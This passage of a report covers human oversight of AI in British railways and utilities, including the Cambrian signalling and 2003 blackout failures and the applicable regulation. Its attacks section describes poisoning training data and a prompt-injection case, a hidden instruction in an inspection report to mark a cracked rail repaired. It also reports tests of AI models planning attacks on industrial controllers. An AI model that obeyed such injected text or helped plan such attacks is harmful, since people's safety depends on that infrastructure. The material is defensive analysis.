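Expertise seems to help, but not reliably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong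 answer from an AI.

Because these results vary so much, a railway has to measure how often its own staff catch errors, with its own screens and deadlines, rather than use a catch rate from the literature in the acceptance model.

### Seven principles for railway AI

Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), which does research for the industry, has tried to turn this kind of evidence into guidance. Leach, McCulloch and Arnes (2026), in *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence*, presented seven principles to the International Railway Safety Council. They reviewed 187 papers, mainly about cars, healthcare and aviation, and refined a draft of the principles by interviewing experts. The examples below apply each principle to a traffic-planning tool and are not RSSB's.

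| Principle | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User empowerment | AI makes up for human limits and supports human strengths | The tool compares thousands of train orders, and the signaller judges local problems |
| Ongoing capability development | People stay competent as AI takes on more | Signallers regularly replan without the tool |
| Collaborative human–AI teamwork | People and AI work as partners | The tool revises its plan when a signaller rules out a platform |
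| Transparency and explainability | Users can understand the AI and intervene | The screen shows which track closure led to the advice |
| Calibrated trust | People rely on the AI as much as its performance justifies | Signallers know which disruptions the tool handles badly |
| Ethical awareness | AI respects social and cultural norms | Managers check whether one town's trains always wait |
| Proactive organisational readiness | The company prepares itself and its staff | Everyone knows who can overrule the tool before it goes live |

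Leach's *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors* illustrates two of the principles with an invented scenario. An AI camera system watches station platforms for safety risks. Auditors checked it for bias on characteristics such as race and gender before it went into service. A safety officer notices that it keeps flagging people in hoodies and reports this. Investigators find that the AI has learned to associate hoodies with trespassing. Engineers recalibrate it and then monitor it in case the bias returns.

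Anna succeeds because all four requirements for oversight are met. She sees the same error many times, investigators can find its cause, she can report it without having to handle an emergency, and engineers can correct the system. The error would be much harder to catch if the AI had learned that people in suits never trespass. It would raise no alarm for a man in a suit on the track, so Anna would have no pattern of alarms to notice. Someone would have to search the footage that the AI had ignored to find the error.

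The principles are a useful checklist for designers, but they don't specify how many errors a supervisor should catch or how to test this. They also partly conflict, since treating software as a teammate may encourage people to trust it more than its performance justifies. Leach and colleagues call them an initial contribution and plan to refine them on real projects. RSSB is also developing a toolkit for evaluating AI.

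### Ways to improve the catch rate

Training alone is unlikely to be enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, with case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and army and navy air defence. Warnings help people notice errors. In one of the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had received a warning reported noticing mistakes in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. However, people who notice some mistakes may still miss a particular one.

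**Showing uncertainty.** In *Making sure artificial intelligence works in harmony with people*, Leach suggests an assistant that offers several options with a confidence rating for each. This lets people concentrate on doubtful cases. Suppose the AI marks 10% of its advice as doubtful, and that advice contains 80% of its errors. If signallers catch 90% of the errors in the doubtful advice and 20% of those in the rest, they catch 76% overall. They still miss most of the errors in the advice that isn't marked as doubtful. The ratings help only if they match how often the AI is right.

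Explanations are less dependable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations work better when they make the advice easy to check. "Hold the branch train because platform 2 is closed" is a good explanation because the signaller can look at platform 2. A list of 40 weighted factors would only make the advice look more authoritative. Zieger and Richta want the German assistant to show the effects of each recommendation next to the trains concerned, which should make checking easier.

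If signallers choose a train order before they see the AI's choice, they can't simply adopt it, and any disagreement gives them a reason to look again. *Trusting the Tool* lists asking for the person's judgement first among the methods that reduce over-reliance. But it takes time. A controller who has one minute and needs 40 seconds to form an opinion would have 20 seconds left to compare the two plans and act. The method suits maintenance decisions and plans drafted in advance much better than decisions at a junction in a busy hour. A control centre could still use it on a small sample of live decisions to measure how often its staff and the AI disagree.

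**Inserting test cases.** A system can occasionally show a supervisor a planted error and record whether they catch it. Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea with 290 people on a website where users label medical images. Only 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. The site mixed in images with known answers and told users at once whether they had judged those correctly. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images but raised more false alarms, which on a railway could stop trains.

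Test cases are most useful for measuring the catch rate. A signaller who receives 160 suggestions in a shift, of which one in 1,000 is wrong, will meet about 32 wrong ones in 200 shifts. Nobody will know about the ones the signaller missed unless they caused visible trouble. Planting one error per shift would give 200 results over the same period. If the signaller caught 160 of the planted errors, the catch rate would be 80%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The software must cancel a planted error automatically if the signaller accepts it, and staff must never dismiss a real warning because they think it is a test. It is therefore safer to start with recorded camera footage than with live route setting.

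**Practising without the AI.** Regular manual work should slow the loss of skill, but in live service it would cause delays. In Balfe and colleagues' simulator, signallers scored ten points lower when they set every route by hand. Practising at quiet times would cause less delay but would not prepare anyone for a major disruption, so simulators are the better choice for rare, difficult cases. Mussi and colleagues hope for systems in which people and AI keep learning from each other, but say real examples are still limited.

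**Limiting workload.** In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, each one-point rise in workload, on a scale from 1 to 10, made people 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the software had missed. If that figure refers to odds, someone who normally catches 80% of errors would catch about 70% after a one-point rise and 57% after two. A control centre could hide minor suggestions during a disruption or bring in a second controller. The tests with an autopilot suggest that too little work is also a risk. The effect of time pressure is less clear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, concludes that it may depend on the task.

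Test cases should come first, because they show whether any of the other remedies is working.

### When approval makes things worse

Some critics object that requiring human approval can make a system less safe. Return to the AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, with a supervisor who catches 90% of its errors. Suppose the supervisor also rejects 5% of good advice, and that 2% of the decisions made instead cause harm:

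accepted errors: 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001
harm from rejecting good advice: 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.001

The total is about 1.1 harmful actions per 1,000 cases, slightly more than if the AI had acted alone. This outcome becomes more likely as the AI improves, because a larger share of the rejections will be mistakes.

How serious this objection is depends on what happens after a rejection. When a signaller rejects a suggested train order, the trains usually keep to the timetable order or wait at a red signal, so a wrong rejection mostly causes delay. If only one rejection in 10,000 caused harm, the second line of the calculation would shrink to 0.000005 and approval would be well worth having. The objection is much stronger for power grids and air traffic control, where doing nothing can itself cause the accident.

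People and AI can also check the same thing separately, as track inspectors and monitoring software can. In an example from *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 40% together miss 8%. This depends on the person looking as hard as they would without the AI. If people came to trust the AI and caught only half of the hazards it missed, the two together would miss 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, the same as the person working alone.

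Another objection is that human approval exists mainly so that there is someone to blame. A company that buys an unreliable tool and tells signallers to approve its output can then blame accidents on them. Britain's rail regulator, the ORR, warns in *Human Factors and Ergonomics* that people have to make up for flaws in system design and may get the blame when something goes wrong.

Defenders of approval reply that a named person has a reason to be careful and the authority to refuse, and that passengers deserve an answer from someone who could have acted differently. This argument is good only if the person could have acted differently. Investigators could test this by giving 50 competent signallers the same screen, workload and number of seconds, without telling them which case contains the error. If 45 of them catch it, it is reasonable to ask why the signaller on duty did not, but if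 only ten do, the fault lies mainly with the design and the managers who approved it.

Companies could run the same test before an accident, but they rarely seem to. A researcher behind the experiment with teachers said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". A railway should not count its staff's approval as a safeguard in its safety case until it has measured how many errors they catch.

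## Unannounced failures, shared faults and cyberattacks

A careful supervisor can still miss a failure if every screen shows that the system is working. This happened on a Welsh railway in 2017 and in an American electricity control room in 2003. In both cases, part of an ordinary computer system without AI stopped working and staff got no warning.

### Missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used ETCS Level 2 since 2011, so drivers read speed limits from a display in the cab instead of signs beside the track. In October 2017, seven temporary limits were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains how the limits disappeared:

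1. Just after 11 pm on 19 October, the Radio Block Centre detected a conflict between movement authorities and restarted. Its designers intended this as a safe response, and it happened 10 to 12 times a year.
2. The restart erased the temporary limits from the centre's memory. A separate server should have sent them again, but one part of its software had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.
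3. The same part of the software updated the signallers' screen. The screen therefore kept showing the limits from before the restart, with green flags to indicate that they were in force.
4. Signallers had to compare the screen with a printed list before letting trains run again. Everything on the screen indicated that it was safe to do so.

The next morning, three trains ran over the line before anyone reported a problem. A fourth went through a 30 km/h limit near a level crossing at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the driver then reported a fault with the display. A person at a crossing who can first see a train when it is 167 metres away has 20 seconds to get clear if it is travelling at 30 km/h, but only 7.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

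Speed limits needed SIL 4 protection, but the server met only SIL 2, so the supplier relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The check could work only if the screen got its data by a separate route, and nobody had written this requirement down. The signallers could not have found this failure by comparing the screen with the printed list, however carefully they did it.

A French high-speed line had been due to use a similar design, but its engineers moved the limits to memory that survives a restart. The supplier considered this change unnecessary in Wales because signallers checked the screen. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said that digital railways need to detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) reports that the regulator, ORR, closed the last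 of the five recommendations in March 2024, more than six years after the incident.

### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had lost its alarm system nearly two hours earlier. The table is based on the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

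| Time | What happened | What the control room knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | Alarms stopped, with no warning that they had |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected | An operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report |
| 14:41 | The main server failed, and the stalled alarm program moved to the backup | IT staff got an automatic message but did not tell the operators |
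| 14:54 | The backup server failed too | Screens took up to 59 seconds to update, instead of 1 to 3 |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines hit a tree and disconnected | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restarted the main server and believed they had fixed it | Still no alarms |
| 15:41 | The third line disconnected | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator told IT staff that the alarms were not working | IT staff had not known about the alarms |
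| Just after 16:00 | The blackout began | |

The lines disconnected because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them, not because the alarms failed. The first line failed while carrying only 44% of its rated load. But without alarms, operators lost most of an hour in which they might have reduced the load on the remaining lines. For much of this time, the rest of the control system was still collecting accurate data, which operators could have searched by hand. They didn't know they needed to, because FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system.

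### What AI would change

Both failures left visible clues. On the Cambrian line, the green flags normally returned one by one after a restart, but this time they all returned at once. In Ohio, chart recorders began drawing flat lines. An AI system trained to notice unusual patterns might have spotted either clue. A simpler fixed rule, which raises an alarm whenever a display has received no new data for 30 seconds, would probably have caught both failures.

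That rule would not catch a typical AI error. A model can produce a new answer every second and be wrong every time because someone has knocked the camera out of position. The program has not crashed, so it sends no error message. A language model could also make old data more convincing. If signallers had asked an AI assistant whether the speed limits were in force, and it used the same data as their screen, it would have answered yes.

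When a detector rarely raises an alarm, its failure is especially hard to notice. If a control room normally gets 30 alarms an hour at random times, the chance of ten minutes without one is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so staff should soon suspect a fault. A working trespass camera that averages one alarm a month has a 37% chance of a month without any. A railway therefore has to test it, for example by regularly feeding in a picture of a person on the track and confirming that an alarm reaches the controller. Checking only that the computer is running is not enough, since FirstEnergy's server passed that kind of check at 15:08 while its alarms were still not working.

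### Shift, drift and model updates

Changes in a model's surroundings can also make it unreliable by causing distribution shift, which is a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it receives in use. In an extreme case, the York researchers' detector found no signals in British images taken from 400 metres. Tests on images like those in its training data would not have revealed this problem.

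The data an AI system receives can change overnight, as with the first heavy snow, or drift slowly, as when a camera lens gets dirtier or a motor wears. Updating the model also changes the errors it makes.

| Change | Example | How to detect it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift | First heavy snow | Compare new inputs with the training data | Inputs that look familiar but now mean something else |
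| Gradual drift | A lens gets dirtier | Track results over time and inspect a sample | A decline too small to stand out from chance |
| Model update | A supplier installs a new version | Run the old and new versions on the same data | Cases missing from the test data |

Alstom's trial on points machines shows how difficult it can be to detect drift. Its model flagged 178 movements in 121 days, or about ten a week. If flags occur independently and nothing has changed, the chance of 20 or more in a week is below 1%, and the chance of none is far lower. Either would justify an investigation. But if the model began missing a third of the faults, it would flag about seven movements a week, and engineers might need a month or more to distinguish that drop from chance variation. In practice they might need longer, because one failing machine can produce several flags in a row.

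Fewer flags could mean that the machines are healthier or that the model is missing more faults. To find out which, engineers have to inspect some of the machines the model hasn't flagged. Railways buy the model to avoid such inspections, but a small random sample may be enough.

An update can improve a model's average performance and still create new dangers. Suppose the old version misses 100 obstacles in a set of test images and the new one misses 80. If the old version detected 50 of those 80, the update fixed 70 mistakes and introduced 50. Staff may have learned to allow for the old mistakes, such as poor detection at dusk, but they will not expect the new ones. Engineers should therefore examine every case where the two versions disagree, run the new one in shadow mode, and keep the old one ready to reinstall. They should also recheck the alarm threshold, because a score of 93% from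 the new version may not mean the same as 93% from the old one.

### How shared faults defeat backups

Railways and utilities often protect themselves by duplicating equipment, which works best when the duplicates fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose two channels each fail 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or about once every 14 months, and staff repair a failed channel within an hour. Both are out of action together only if one fails while the other is under repair. Either can fail first, so the rate is:

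2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻⁴ per hour × 1 hour = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

Now suppose that 10% of faults disable both channels at once, perhaps because they use the same power supply or contain the same software mistake. These common-cause failures alone occur at a rate of:

0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is 500 times higher. If losing both channels were dangerous, the pair would drop from the SIL 3 range to just outside the SIL 1 range.

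| Arrangement | Rate of complete failure | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, no shared faults | 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 5,700 years |
| Two channels, 10% of faults shared | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 11 years |
| Three channels, 10% of faults shared by all | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 11 years |
| Two channels, 1% of faults shared | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 110 years |
| Two channels, no shared faults, but failures last 30 days because nobody notices | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 8 years |

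Adding a third channel barely helps, because the shared faults disable it too. Reducing the proportion of shared faults helps much more. The last row shows that an unannounced failure can do as much damage as a shared one, because a backup that failed three weeks ago offers no protection, even if it was independent.

The Cambrian and Ohio systems both had a backup that shared the original fault. In Wales, the upload and the screen used to check it depended on the same part of the software. In Ohio, the backup server received the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Running two copies of one AI model on separate computers protects against a broken computer, but if one copy misjudges a picture, the other will too.

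### One supplier at many sites

The same calculation applies to a supplier with many customers. If 40 control centres use one planning tool from one cloud supplier, with the failure rates above, each centre loses the tool about 0.9 times a year. If these failures are unrelated, the network has about 35 a year, almost always one at a time, and a small reserve of staff can cover them. If 10% are shared, all 40 centres lose the tool in the same hour about once every 11 years. Each centre still loses it about 0.9 times a year, so no centre could discover this risk from its own records.

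Everyone would notice a complete outage, but a bad update could be harder to detect because all 40 centres could receive the same bad advice. A controller who telephoned a neighbouring centre for a second opinion would find that its tool gave the same advice.

Sharing a model also has a safety benefit. If a mistake appears once in 40 years of use at one centre, it will appear about once a year across the whole network, and a single correction can fix it everywhere. A network can keep most of this benefit and reduce the danger by installing each update at two centres first and waiting a month before installing it elsewhere. Using a second supplier would give more protection, but it would cost more and divide the experience between two models. A second supplier also helps only if the two suppliers don't build on the same underlying model or rent the same data centre.

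### Attacks on deployed AI

Rates of accidental failure are a poor guide to the risk of attack. A model that misreads one image in ten million may rarely fail by chance, but an attacker who finds such an image can show it to the camera repeatedly. An attacker can also disable two independent channels at the same time.

Some attacks begin before the model enters service. If someone alters the training data, for instance by labelling pictures of a certain defect as healthy track, the model may pass ordinary tests but miss only that defect. Engineers can limit who may change the data and keep a separate set of test examples they have checked themselves. Frequent retraining on live data helps a model keep up with drift, but it also gives attackers more chances to insert false examples.

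Other attacks make sensors give false readings. The AI then works as designed on those readings, and a fixed limit may not help if they are plausible. The best protection is a second measurement based on a different physical principle, like the one from the waterworks analyser.

Language models are vulnerable to their own kind of attack, called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model will process. The attack can work because the model receives instructions and information as the same kind of text. Suppose a railway uses an assistant to summarise contractors' inspection reports, and one report contains a hidden instruction to mark a cracked rail as repaired. An engineer may catch the false summary if the assistant can only draft summaries, but if it can also close repair orders, the rail may be left unrepaired. Limiting what the assistant can do is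 therefore more dependable than trying to filter out every hidden instruction.

An AI tool can create a security risk even if nobody attacks the model. Operators often keep operational technology on separate networks, but AI may need a constant feed of data from those networks, and its supplier may want remote access for updates. Attackers could use either connection to reach the equipment. A monitoring tool can avoid much of this risk with a one-way link that lets data out and nothing in. That doesn't work for AI that sets routes or chemical doses, because it has to send its decisions back to the equipment.

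### Attacks that use AI

Hackers can also use AI to attack a utility that doesn't use it. Attacks on utilities were a serious problem in the summer of 2026. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that hackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July. Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran of attacks in at least a dozen states (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, and experts told CBS News that many lack defences (CBS News, *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*).

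Hackers targeted utilities long before they had AI tools, so these attacks alone are not evidence of AI-assisted hacking. The clearest evidence comes from the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory by five US agencies. The agencies report that unidentified attackers are using AI-generated programs, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The targeted sectors include energy and water.

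The agencies think the attackers are probably gathering information and preparing to cause disruption later. They say AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools. Attackers with access to the controllers could interfere with safety interlocks and emergency shutdown systems, which are meant to limit the damage when other controls fail.

*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop attacks on controllers used by water utilities. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos tested ten unnamed models on planning attacks against industrial systems. The researchers gave each model information about possible targets and asked it to work out the steps to a stated goal. They made 2,520 attempts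 to produce complete plans.

| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker cannot cut off a user who misuses it. Because an attacker can keep trying, the 36.2% success rate may matter more than it first appears. If attempts were independent, five would produce at least one successful plan about 89% of the time, although the attacker would still have to recognise which plan was good.

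An attacker with a successful plan still has to get into the network and make the plan work on real equipment, which may not behave as expected. Frenos sells security products, so it benefits from concern about such attacks. But its researchers used a fairly simple setup, and one of its founders said a more capable one could have helped the models. Even failed attacks can do harm, because unexpected commands can disrupt industrial equipment.

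A utility that avoids AI can still be attacked by hackers who use it, so it needs ordinary security measures, such as keeping controllers off the public internet, installing updates and replacing default passwords. AI makes these measures more urgent because more attackers can now find and exploit the weaknesses they address. Defending deployed AI requires additional measures, such as protecting training data and restricting what a language model can do.

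### What the cyber agencies recommend

The agencies' advice on using AI safely in operational technology is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA published it in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It is voluntary and has four principles:

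1. **Understand AI.** Staff should know how it can fail, including through drift and false alarms, and keep the skills to work without it.
2. **Consider whether to use it.** Owners should first ask if established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should control access to their data, and require suppliers to disclose AI features and explain when customers can switch them off.
3. **Establish governance and testing.** Owners should decide who is responsible for what, and test the AI away from live equipment first.
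4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Owners should record what the AI does, watch for changes in its behaviour and have a way to bypass it.

The agencies illustrate the second principle with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The company also wants false alarms to be rare, and alerts to give operators enough context to act without wearing them out. But it sets no maximum number of false alarms, so a company that copied this example would have a savings target without knowing how many false alarms its staff could handle.

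The agencies advise against using language models for any safety decision, because the models can produce plausible but false information. The agencies expect most machine learning close to the equipment to be of other kinds, and language models to be used mainly in business systems, possibly with data exported from the operational network. This advice still allows a language model to draft signalling rules that engineers and a solver then check. It is less clear whether the advice allows a model to summarise alarms for an operator, who makes the decision but may never look at an alarm that the summary leaves out.

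The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop, except in limited cases. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety limits or separate sensors to trigger a human decision. This is sensible for a waterworks, where staff usually have time to think, but less helpful on a power grid where operators have five minutes to act. The agencies do not specify how much time an operator needs or how many errors the operator should catch. Because of automation bias, operators who approve the AI's decisions may also catch fewer errors than the agencies hope.

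Their advice on fallback applies more widely. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must get before they switch, and include AI failures in their emergency plans.

### Why fallback needs preparation

Manual operation can work well. In August 2026, two New Jersey water utilities lost their automated systems in cyberattacks and switched to manual control. Both reported no disruption to service, according to ABC13 Houston's *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran* (2026). Water utilities store water, which gives staff time to reach pumps and valves.

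Railways usually have to reduce traffic when signalling fails. After the failure on the Cambrian line, which is quiet, staff kept trains moving with spoken and written instructions, and normal working did not resume until 15:50, almost six hours after the driver had passed through the section where the speed limit was missing. If a busier area needed 40 spoken permissions an hour and each took four minutes, one signaller could give only 15 an hour, so the area would need three signallers. If the railway had cut staffing to one signaller because AI did most of the routine work, it could run fewer than half of the area's trains. A fault that affected 40 control centres at once would require extra signallers at all of them, and no shared reserve would be large enough.

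Staff also need equipment, records and emergency manuals that do not depend on the failed system. FirstEnergy's few charts with direct connections to the grid kept working throughout the afternoon, but they mostly showed frequency, which was of little use for finding a disconnected line. On the Cambrian line, staff had to enter every speed limit again by hand, which requires an accurate list stored outside that system.

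Practice keeps skills fresh and also reveals hidden dependencies. During a drill, a control centre might discover that its backup radios use the same power supply as the main ones, or that nobody on the night shift has a password for the local controls. Staff also need to test the real equipment, because a simulator will not reveal that a backup radio has a flat battery.

Staff should also practise deciding when to switch. Once FirstEnergy's operators knew about the alarm failure, they and the IT staff discussed restarting the whole control system. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart. Restarting half an hour earlier might have been much less risky. If staff agreed on a limit in advance, such as switching after five minutes without a successful test alarm, they would be less likely to wait until switching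 had become too dangerous.

Returning to normal operation also needs care. On the Cambrian line, staff first sent a test train through at reduced speed, and its driver confirmed that the limits appeared in the cab. FirstEnergy's IT staff, by contrast, relied on the server's own diagnostics and did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. On the Cambrian line, nobody saved the event logs before the system overwrote them, so investigators had to use a laboratory replica and could conclude only that a corrupted database was the probable cause. With AI, staff would also need to save the version of the model and the data it was using, or engineers might never be able to reproduce the error.

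## What safety regulators and the law require

In Britain, legal responsibility for managing these risks falls mainly on the company that runs the trains or the infrastructure, known as the duty holder, rather than on the AI's supplier. The main rules are the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 (ROGS). They contain no separate duties for AI, but they cover any equipment or working method that affects railway safety.

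### From proposal to use on a British railway

Suppose Network Rail wants to use AI at level crossings that signallers watch by camera. Today, a signaller lowers the barriers, looks at the picture and presses a button to confirm that nobody is trapped. Only then can the signals clear for a train. The AI would examine the same picture and either show "clear" or draw a box around an object. The signaller would still press the button, so a human would remain in the loop.

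Network Rail must already have a safety management system, which sets out who is responsible for what, how the company controls risks and how it checks that the controls work. According to ORR's *ROGS*, a mainline company cannot run trains or manage track until ORR has accepted its safety management system and issued a safety certificate or authorisation. This acceptance covers how the company manages risk, so ORR does not approve every new product. The company must also make sure that staff in safety-critical jobs are competent, fit and not too tired. This applies to signallers, but ROGS doesn't specify how to test whether they can catch an AI's mistakes.

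For a change to the mainline railway, the company then follows the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment, which Britain kept from EU law:

1. The company decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily staff could monitor or reverse it.
2. If the change is significant, the company defines the system, including the people who work with it.
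3. It identifies the hazards, such as a "clear" message while a child is on the crossing, and records who must control each one.
4. It shows that each risk is acceptable, using a code of practice, a comparison with a similar system or a direct estimate.
5. An independent assessment body examines this work and reports on it.
6. The company declares in writing that it has controlled the hazards.

If the company decides that the change is not significant, it can skip the independent assessment, but it must still record its reasons and manage the risk. An advisory tool can change how carefully a person looks before making the final decision, but a company might still be tempted to call the change not significant because the tool doesn't make that decision.

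Suppose signallers without the software miss one trapped object in 1,000. The software misses one in 100, and signallers always react when it draws a box. The only dangerous cases left are the objects that both miss:

0.01 × share of the software's misses that the signaller also misses

If signallers come to trust the software and overlook half of the objects it misses, five in every 1,000 objects will go undetected. That is five times as many as before, even though the railway has only added a check. Signallers would have to spot at least 90% of the objects the software misses for the new arrangement to be as safe as the old one. The company therefore needs to measure the share they do spot before it can show that the change is safe. The Common Safety Method requires the company to treat the signaller as part of the system, but sets no minimum for this share.

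The method also includes design targets for equipment. The strictest is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, for functions whose failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths. The legal definition of a "technical system" excludes human operators and their actions, so a company cannot count an alert signaller as part of the equipment's reliability and must justify relying on the signaller separately.

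Metros and other railways outside the mainline rules follow a different procedure called safety verification. If a change brings a new or significantly higher risk, the operator must appoint an independent competent person, who may be one of its own employees. Tramways, and systems that run no faster than 40 km/h, need a written safety management system but no certificate.

### Authorisation and later changes

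Some products also need authorisation under the Railways (Interoperability) Regulations 2011. ORR checks that new, upgraded or renewed trains and infrastructure meet common technical standards and work with the rest of the mainline network. An obstacle detector that watched the track in place of a driver would probably need authorisation as part of the train. A tool that advises on the order of trains usually would not, because European railway law treats traffic management as an operating activity rather than a physical part of the railway.

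Once the crossing software is in use, the company has to assess later changes as well. Under the Common Safety Method, it must consider a new change together with earlier ones that it judged too small to be significant. This matters for AI because suppliers may update a model often. If each monthly update made the model miss 3% more objects than the version before, no single update would look alarming, but after a year it would miss 43% more:

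1.03¹² ≈ 1.43

A change in the signaller's job can matter as much as a change in the software. If the software seems to work well, managers may ask one signaller to watch eight crossings instead of four. ORR's *Command, controlling and signalling* describes a similar problem in the twelve large centres that are taking over Britain's signalling. Combining workstations sometimes gave signallers more work than they could manage, and Network Rail needed temporary measures until it found a permanent solution. ORR expects companies to assess workload before such changes, but acknowledges that mental workload is still hard to measure and predict.

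| Step | Who decides | What it covers about human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Company, with ORR's acceptance | Competence, fitness and fatigue of staff |
| Common Safety Method | Company | People's part in the system, and hazards from their mistakes |
| Independent assessment | Assessment body | Whether the evidence supports the company's assumptions about staff |
| Authorisation | ORR | Mainly technical standards and compatibility |
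| Use and later changes | Company, with ORR inspections | Whether people's tasks or workload have changed |

Oversight therefore comes up at most steps, but never as a separate test that a product must pass. That could change slightly. In 2025 ORR reviewed ROGS for the government and concluded that the regulations were working well. One of the review's 11 recommendations, according to ORR's *Impact of ROGS*, is that the Department for Transport consult on requiring domestic rail operators to build human and organisational factors into their safety management systems. A 2018 EU regulation already requires this of railways in member states. Such a duty would give inspectors a clearer basis for asking how a company knows that its signallers can supervise an AI.

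The review also proposed that mainline operators stop sending ORR annual safety reports. That would cut paperwork, but ORR would lose one regular opportunity to spot problems that several companies have with the same software. It would have to rely more on inspections and incident reports.

In *Chief Inspector's review*, which covers 2025–26, Britain's chief rail inspector, Hines, writes that companies' checks too often show that arrangements exist on paper, with limited evidence that staff carry them out effectively. A rule that signallers must check every AI recommendation could easily have the same problem, with the rule documented but little evidence that signallers check effectively.

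Sometimes it is better to stop relying on a human check. In the Cambrian failure, signallers checked speed limits on a screen that was wrong. Investigators recommended, among other things, that the supplier find a technical solution so that nobody had to verify the uploaded limits by hand, rather than asking for more careful checking.

### The regulator's action plan

In January 2026, three government ministers asked ORR to explain how it would enable safe innovation with AI. ORR published its answer, the *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), on 29 May. It decided to apply its existing safety and economic rules instead of writing new ones for a particular technology. "Our role is not to regulate AI itself," ORR wrote. It wants to make sure that companies' use of AI in regulated activities is transparent, auditable and consistent with their existing legal duties.

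The plan contains six actions. ORR gives the deadlines as quarters of the financial year, which begins in April.

| Action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a Digital Safety Strategy and a Strategic Risk Chapter on digital systems | September 2026 |
| 2. Update guidance on how ROGS and the Common Safety Method apply to digital technology, including AI | December 2026 |
| 3. Report on how AI is being used in interoperability authorisation | March 2027 |
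| 4. Use AI to analyse monitoring data, complaints and help for passengers who need assistance | September 2026 |
| 5. Find out what stops data suppliers from publishing data, and where anonymised or synthetic data could help | December 2026 |
| 6. Report on whether regulatory sandboxes and similar methods could support AI | March 2027 |

The first two actions matter most for safety. ORR promised in *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail* (2026) to publish the strategy and risk chapter by the end of September, but neither appears to have come out by early December. ORR has begun work on the updated guidance and plans to publish it by the end of 2026. Companies introducing AI in autumn 2026 therefore seem to have had the legal duties without the promised explanation of how to meet them.

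Under the strategy outlined in the action plan, companies would use their safety management systems to manage digital risks, including those from AI, as they do other safety risks. They would also work more closely with manufacturers. The risk chapter would add guidance for each stage of a system's life.

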